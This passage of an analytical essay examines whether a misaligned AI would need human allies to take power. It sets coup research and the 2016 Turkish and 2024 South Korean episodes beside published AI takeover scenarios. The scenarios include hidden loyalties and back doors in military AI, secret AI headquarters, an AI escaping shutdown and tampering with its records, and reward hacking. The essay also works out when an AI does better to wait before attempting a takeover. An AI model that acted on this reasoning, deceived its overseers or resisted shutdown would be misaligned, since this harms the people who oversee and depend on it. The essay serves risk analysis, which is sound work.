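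In all four cases, soldiers or police who served somebody else either obeyed the new ruler or stood aside, so a plotter doesn't necessarily need troops of its own. But the soldiers stood aside for a recognised leader, usually because a king, a general or a party had told them to. An AI would need a leader like that to speak for it, so it would again face the difficulties of finding and keeping a human ally.

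### What soldiers expect of each other

Coups give a better idea of how often seizures of power fail. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts, of which 227, almost exactly half, succeeded. McGowan's figures for sub-Saharan Africa, cited in the discussion of leaks, give a success rate of 43% for coups that were attempted. If we also count reported plots that never became attempts, the rate falls to about one in four. Nearly all these plotters had at least some soldiers on their side, so the rate for plotters with none should be lower.

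In *Seizing Power* (2014), which drew on interviews with people who had taken part in coups in Ghana, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that a coup's success depends more on coordination among officers than on which side is stronger or which side they prefer. Officers want to avoid both a civil war and ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters seize the radio station early because a confident broadcast can convince the whole army that the coup has already succeeded.

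A small calculation, which is not Singh's, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability q. Ending up on the losing side costs L, and standing by the government is worth v to the officer whatever happens. The officer joins the coup if

q > 1/2 + v / (2L).

If L is 10 and v is 2, the officer likes the government but will join a coup that seems more than 60% likely to succeed. An officer who dislikes the government just as much (a v of −2) will not join until the chance reaches 40%. A rumour that moved everyone's estimate from 35% to 65% would win over both of them. Loyalty makes a large difference only if it is strong compared with the fear of losing. An officer with a v of 8, for example, will not join until the chance reaches 90%.

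An AI without soldiers could probably achieve the most with words alone during a coup. It would have to mislead officers for only a few hours, so it would hardly matter if its lies were gradually found out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a hypothetical case in which plotters hack an AI system that most of an army relies on for advice. The system then tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

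The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 suggests how tricking soldiers into taking part in a coup could go wrong. Soldiers seized the state broadcaster and made an announcer read their statement. President Erdoğan later appeared on another channel, by video call on a journalist's phone, and told people to go into the streets. Many of the conscripts and cadets involved said later that their officers had told them it was an exercise. That story no longer helped the officers much once crowds had surrounded the soldiers. An AI might jam the president's call or fake one of its own, so a government would be safer if its commanders had agreed in advance on a way to check orders without relying on anything they saw on a screen.

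South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, could give orders through the ordinary legal chain of command when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. He sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which could cancel the decree. Staff barricaded the doors with furniture, crowds gathered outside, and members of parliament climbed over the fence. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members met and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

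Prosecutors later counted more than 1,500 soldiers in the operation, easily enough to clear a building full of unarmed people. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the members out, but he did not obey. Few soldiers openly mutinied, but many moved slowly and avoided using force. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it cited the soldiers' passive conduct and citizens' resistance as reasons parliament had been able to vote.

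Other soldiers have gone further. In August 1991 officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But one refusal is not always enough. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers under other commanders killed at least hundreds of people. Refusal protects people if it spreads faster than the ruler can find replacements. The Chinese leadership had two weeks to find them, while the ruler in Seoul had only a few hours.

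### Force without consent

However, future armies may contain fewer people who can refuse orders. Forethought argues that even dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, and that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this need. Robot soldiers that obeyed the president would have cleared the Assembly in Seoul, because neither the risk of prison nor the sight of a relative in the crowd would have deterred them.

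The report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, but most of the routes to armed force it describes would also be open to a misaligned AI. An army might deploy machines that put one leader's orders above the law, in which case an AI would need to control or impersonate only that leader. An AI that helped to design the machines might give them a hidden loyalty to itself. An AI could also hack the machines. Normally nobody could take over all of an army's systems at once, but if the same few AI systems had designed most of them in a hurry, they might share weaknesses. Cortés did something similar in 1520, when he captured the force sent to arrest him and roughly tripled his own. The remaining route is to build weapons in secret, which is very difficult today because it takes so many people, any of whom might reveal the plan.

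Competition between countries would push armies towards automation even if their generals saw the danger. A cautious army could lose a war to a reckless one, and the risk of a coup may seem remote by comparison. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1.

This could matter even if an army were only partly automated. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, perhaps 2,000 soldiers, when those troops could keep other forces from intervening. If Singh is right, a few battalions can win because the rest of the army decides that the matter is settled and that life under the new government will be bearable. Human officers would have much less reason to accept a government of machines, so an AI with the equivalent of three robot battalions might still need a general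 or a president to claim victory publicly. It would not need a human leader if it had enough machines to defeat everyone else.

Forethought proposes several ways to preserve a check like soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Militaries could buy AI systems from several independent suppliers and divide command so that no one person controls enough machines for a coup. Developers could also train the systems to disobey illegal orders. This training is difficult because authorities disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. It also gives the least protection against a misaligned AI, which might pass every test of obedience to the law and then ignore it. Separate suppliers and divided command would help against both human coups and misaligned AI, as long as the different systems didn't share a weakness or collude.

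### How far the machines had got

Armies have so far automated killing much more than control. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year. Most have had human pilots, though some can steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the connection. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an assault near Kharkiv that used only ground robots and drones, and in July 2025 another said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. People operated these machines remotely, and others had to repair, load and charge them.

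Forethought's 2025 report described existing military AI as designed exclusively to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. It also said that its scenarios required far more capable systems. AI improved a great deal over the next year and a half, but the robots it would need improved more slowly. Humanoid robots were still slow at loading parts in a factory, and they could not have searched the Assembly in Seoul room by room while people threw furniture at them.

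An AI that wanted armed force in late 2026 would have had to rely on people for most of it. Hacked drones could have killed a minister or frightened one into resigning, but they could not have occupied the ministry. The crews who kept the drones flying would also have noticed them attacking their own government. How quickly this protection disappears depends less on how clever AI becomes than on how many machines armies buy and whether those machines still need crews.

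## Which takeover scenarios depend on human allies

Drones that need human crews delay an AI only if its takeover plan requires armed force before armies have automated. Other plans need different kinds of human help, or none. The plans differ in how many people must knowingly help, how long they must help, what the AI must promise them, and who supplies the force.

Kokotajlo concluded from the example of Cortés that an AI could advise one human faction in a war and become its real ruler. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a company leader secretly makes his AIs loyal to himself. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, Cold Takes, 2022) imagines a huge population of AIs acting together, as do *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) and *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano,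 2023). In a 2026 variation on *AI 2027*, superhuman AIs from rival developers compete for control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without any plot.

| Scenario | Who must knowingly help | For how long | What the AI must promise | Who supplies the force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: an AI advises one side in a war | That side's leaders, number not stated | Until they win | Victory | That side's army |
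| AI Futures Project: an AI works through a company leader | One leader, who may be wrong about whom the AI serves | A month to plant the loyalty, over a year to reach the weapons | Nothing he doesn't think he has | The army's own weapons, through hidden back doors |
| Karnofsky: AIs set up a headquarters | "A few" allies in one version, otherwise not stated | Not stated | Money and better treatment later | Weapons the AIs build or hijack |
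| Christiano: AIs already run most things | Nobody mentioned | Does not arise | Nothing mentioned | AIs that people have already put in charge |
| 2026 variation on *AI 2027*: rival AIs bargain | Leaders of over a dozen countries, a few terrorist groups | About a month before the AIs settle | Protection from the United States, political gain | Drones and missiles that governments hand over |
| Kulveit and colleagues: people hand over power gradually | Nobody | No fixed period | Nothing | The state's automated police and army |

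These writers mostly wanted to show that people could lose control, so they say little about the helpers.

### Advising the winning side

In Kokotajlo's version, thousands of people may fight on the AI's side, but many of them would have fought anyway. The AI only has to offer them a better chance of winning, and they bring their own weapons, so leaks and doubtful promises matter little while the war lasts.

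Human allies matter more after the war is won. The generals who took the AI's advice still command the troops, so the AI has to turn its influence over them into control. Cortés had his own soldiers for this. An AI without its own soldiers might win the war for a general who then keeps it as a servant or switches it off.

### A few allies and a headquarters

Karnofsky starts his scenario by assuming that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computers that trained the AI could then run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. An AI population of this size would hardly need people to think or write for it.

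Misaligned AIs would need somewhere safe to run, because people who realised what the AIs were doing could attack or shut down the few sites that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore want at least one "AI headquarters", a property they controlled, where they could do research and build weapons. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land in their own names, so that the authorities would see only a human business. In return, the AIs could give these allies inventions and instructions for making money.

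Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception and threats as ways to recruit these allies, along with a sincere promise that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their friends better. The scenario doesn't explain why anybody would believe this promise, and the earlier calculations suggest that doubt about it could be a serious problem for the AIs.

In another version, people are cautious and run only a few human-level AIs. One AI hacks enough servers to copy itself a few times, recruits a few human allies and earns money, until the allies are running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, the allies might look like a group of traders renting computers.

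The objections apply most strongly to this scenario. The AI starts with no force and little money, and its allies have to keep working for it while both grow. If "a few" means five people and the work takes two years, they have to keep the secret for a total of 120 person-months. At the illustrative leak rate of 1% per person per month, the plan has a 30% chance of staying secret. The AI could improve its odds by hiding its purpose from its allies. A trading firm would be good cover, because the allies could believe that getting rich was the whole plan.

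*A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* asks how an AI would get large numbers of people to help it take over. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their presence and their achievements, which would be hard for an AI on a screen to match. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep everyone else loyal. Governments could freeze its money, and if it held territory they could blockade it. New weapons would also take years to develop. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and people hired online could not build an advanced factory from nothing in a few months.

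It seems less doubtful that an AI could persuade people to help it now that AI has beaten champion debaters by text, although the debaters' audience only had to change an opinion. A human front man remains a serious problem for the AI because he could turn against it, as Mir Qasim did against the East India Company after it made him Nawab of Bengal. The long time needed to build weapons also makes a leak more likely, but this would matter much less to an AI that could take over existing weapons.

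*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, which works through Karnofsky's argument, lists the role of human collaborators among its questions but never gives it a section. It does suggest an easier way for AIs to get a headquarters. If the United States and China were racing to build human-level AI, each might move its research to fortified sites with their own power supply. The staff, who could be isolated and strongly nationalist, would willingly shelter the AIs from foreign spies. It could be hard to tell when the AIs had begun using the same protection to avoid oversight.

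An AI in such a place would not need to bribe anyone or make promises about the distant future, and the building would already have guards. The staff would know they were sheltering AIs, but not that the AIs were misaligned.

### One leader who thinks the AI is his

In AI Futures Project's story, the company leader fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and doesn't log conversations. In August 2027 he orders it to train the company's next models to be secretly loyal to him. The company's monitoring systems would normally catch this, so he asks a few submissive employees for extra access and tells them it is for a confidential investigation into spies.

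Those employees help unwittingly, because the company leader is the only person who knows the plan. By late 2028 the AIs are developing software for the military's autonomous weapons and hiding back doors in it that could be used to take control. He never has to use them, because an ally wins the presidency and he becomes the power behind the president.

The AI in this story is loyal, but AI Futures Project points out that events would look the same from outside if it were misaligned and exploiting him. They might look the same to him too, because he can't inspect the AI's goals. In that case he would also be unwitting, and no human would know the AI's plan.

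The objections about human allies barely apply when the ally is a leader who already believes that the AI is his. The AI doesn't have to promise him anything, he is unlikely to report his own treason, and he has no fellow plotters to compare notes with. The army buys the weapons. The AI's unreliability would deter him only if he suspected it, and AI Futures Project hopes that this suspicion will deter some leaders.

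The story depends on demanding assumptions: one company has a commanding lead, its leader wants to seize power, and nobody can reliably check an AI's goals. Members of the group put the chance of a company leader becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AIs don't take over themselves. That estimate doesn't cover the version in which the AI deceives the leader. They add that a head of state could do something similar.

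They also find that a larger plot can have an advantage the secrecy formula leaves out. A head of security who joins the plot can give the plotters more access and is one less person who might expose them. Extra conspirators could therefore make discovery less likely if they are the people who would otherwise have discovered the plot. But AI Futures Project suspects that powerful AIs would make most of these accomplices unnecessary.

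A company could make the plot depend on people again by requiring several of them to approve any change to training or monitoring. The leader would have to tell them the truth or invent a story that they all still believed after asking questions about it.

### AIs that people have already put in charge

In Christiano's scenario, people have handed AIs a great deal of work before anything goes wrong. AIs run factories and data centres, write most code and do most trading, and they would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AIs, because people can't keep up.

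If one AI misbehaves in this world, the others can stop it or report it, so the danger is that many misbehave at once. Each AI does best by behaving well while a takeover is impossible, but once the AIs could succeed together, each may have a reason to join if it expects the others to. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, and the officers in Singh's account had to make much the same guess about whether others would join. A war could trigger a takeover by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A few AIs behaving strangely could also convince the rest that people were losing control.

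Christiano mentions no human accomplices, and they would probably add little. In his scenario, people have already given the AIs the access they would need to take over, so the unreliability of human allies is no obstacle. However, the AIs could also doubt each other's reliability, and one that proposed a plot to another might actually be writing to a human investigator.

Copies of the same system might have less trouble trusting each other. Cotra describes a company that trains one model, Alex, by rewarding it for good results on many kinds of task, then runs many copies of it to do scientific research. People keep rewarding results that look good but understand less and less of how Alex gets them. Eventually Alex could get more reward by taking control of its own rewards than by pleasing the people who give them. Cotra calls the story simplified and assumes that companies race ahead with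 only basic precautions against a takeover.

Christiano thought outcomes like these were plausible but not very likely, with a probability in the tens of percent. In 2023 he also thought people would probably be all right if every system trained by deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned on them at once. By late 2026 AI was doing far more of the world's work, but most of the machines that could have fought for it still needed human crews.

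### Governments that fear each other more than the AI

The 2026 variation on *AI 2027* comes closest to divide and rule. An American company's AI, Agent-4, secretly works against its developers. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, which then allies with China's leading AI. The American president orders Agent-4 shut down, but copies survive elsewhere. In November 2027 Agent-4 releases itself on the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries.

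The AI argues that governments don't need to trust it completely, because they have even less reason to trust the United States, which will soon be able to dominate them all. It adds that they can watch what it does and switch it off if it stops serving them. More than a dozen governments start using it for minor tasks. As tensions rise, many let it choose targets for drones and missiles.

This plan avoids several of the objections, partly because the governments have armies. Everybody already knows that Agent-4 exists and that Washington considers it dangerous, so the only secret its helpers could leak is its real purpose. Its promises don't need to be fully credible, because the leaders are comparing its offer with a future they expect to be worse. The weavers made the same comparison when an enemy army was about to overrun them.

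Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. When Iran attacks an American company's data centre, the United States strikes back but avoids a wider war. The two AIs conclude that they probably can't escalate the conflict far enough, so they offer a deal to the Americans' loyal AI, and the White House accepts. People keep the Earth, but Agent-4 and its ally get three quarters of the rest of the universe.

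In this story, the AIs try and fail to divide people into a world war, but they still win most of what they wanted because fighting them would mean heavy losses, given the weapons they gained along the way. An AI may therefore be able to use blackmail even if its plan is too weak for a takeover.

The story is not evidence that governments would act like this. Real leaders might refuse to run an AI that had escaped from its developers, especially if they thought the off switch it offered wouldn't work. Agent-4's plan depends on leaders fearing the United States more than they fear Agent-4, and in the story, US allies reject its offer.

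### Losing power without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues start from the ways economies and governments need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies need people as workers and customers, so they mostly produce what people want. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

AI could weaken all of these ties at once. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. As machines do more of the work, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to serve them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states do. Automated police may also let it stop protests before they start.

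Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people rely on a government that no longer depends on them. If it tries to protect people from harmful AI-made media, it gains more control over what they can read. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money lobbying against limits on it.

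In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

People could lose power they couldn't take back even if no AI schemed and each did what its owner asked. Each official who handed a task to an AI could have a sensible reason, such as saving money. There would be no secret to leak, and nobody would need to trust a promise about life after a takeover. The reasons divide and rule might fail therefore don't reduce this risk.

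The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, but some comparisons count against it. Norway has remained a democracy while earning enormous sums from oil, though it was already one when it found the oil. Retired people supply little labour and no soldiers, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to cut their pensions. Laws and habits can evidently protect people whom the state doesn't need. But those laws still depend on human officials, judges and police, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of their work too.

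A misaligned AI could take advantage of the same pressure towards automation. It would not need to bribe a minister to give it control of the power grid if the ministry was already going to do so to cut costs. It also would not need to set governments against each other, since their rivalry would already be pushing them to automate.

### Waiting for a better chance

An AI clever enough to plan a takeover could probably see the weaknesses of human allies as clearly as people can. Alex, the AI in Cotra's scenario, attempts a takeover only when it expects to succeed. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario mostly behave well while they wait, and people build more of them.

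A simple calculation shows how much this changes the value of the objections. Suppose an AI would succeed with probability p if it acted now and P if it acted later, and that there is a chance h that people will replace or retrain it first. If it cares only about taking over, it does better to wait when

(1 − h)P > p.

With the earlier invented figures of a 10% chance of success now and 60% in a year, the AI should wait unless its chance of losing its place is above 83%. If unreliable allies cut its present chance of success to 2%, that threshold rises to 97%. The objections would then delay the attempt without making the later one less likely to succeed. They prevent it only if they also keep P low or if people replace the AI in the meantime. If an AI had a 10% chance today and only a 12% chance next year, it would act now if it thought the risk of being replaced was above about 17%.

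The AIs in the 2026 scenario act early because a stronger American AI is about to overtake them. Real developers also replace their models often, which should make waiting risky for a misaligned AI. But an AI that helped train its successor might pass on its goals, as the secretly loyal AIs do in AI Futures Project's story. It would then lose little by being replaced.

The AI could also choose a route that needs no human allies. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might break the security of the company running them and fake the evidence of their work. They would appear to be making the company money while using its servers as their headquarters. One careful engineer could still foil this plan.

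Delay helps people if they use the time to get better at inspecting AIs and to keep human approval where it matters most, but it helps the AI if armies and power companies use that time to remove people from their operations. An AI that expects them to do so has good reason to wait. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI about to be shut down may act at once.

### Failed attempts as warnings

Some AIs may act too early because they are about to be replaced or misjudge their chances, and people could learn from these failures. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly once people see a chance of winning. In that scenario, scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble don't persuade the world to stop using them.

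Christiano worries about how developers would respond to small failures. If an AI disables a server to hide a mistake and its developers penalise it in training, it might learn to leave servers alone, or it might learn to make sure that nobody can penalise it next time. Christiano finds it unclear which it would learn. If developers penalise every small failure they catch, they could end up with AIs that misbehave only on a scale too large to correct.

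Cotra similarly predicts that penalising Alex for an attempt to seize control would probably make Alex more patient and further warning signs harder to see. Developers would do better to study a failed attempt than to train the model not to repeat it, but studying it could mean withdrawing a profitable model. In 2023 Christiano predicted that people would not give up language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. He had more hope for laboratory experiments that showed the problem clearly before it did serious damage.

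A failed plot with human helpers might be a better warning than a broken server, which engineers can repair in an hour and forget about. An official who has taken bribes from an AI leaves bank records and witnesses, and may end up in court. Unreliable allies could therefore help people even if they don't stop the first plot, because they make the plot harder to hide. The court would still have to work out who was behind the bribes, because the AI could have pretended to be a foreign government.

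The 2026 scenario includes two warnings that only partly work. In the first, an AI knowingly removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Protests follow, Congress passes a law, and the developer raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, but the race goes on. Later, a leaked memo about Agent-4 leads to tests and then to the shutdown order. By then Agent-4 has tampered with its records, so the test results are ambiguous. Chinese experts, steered by their own AI, suspect that the Americans rejected Agent-4 because it wouldn't serve American power. To convince both governments, inspectors from each would have needed the same records before Agent-4 could change them.
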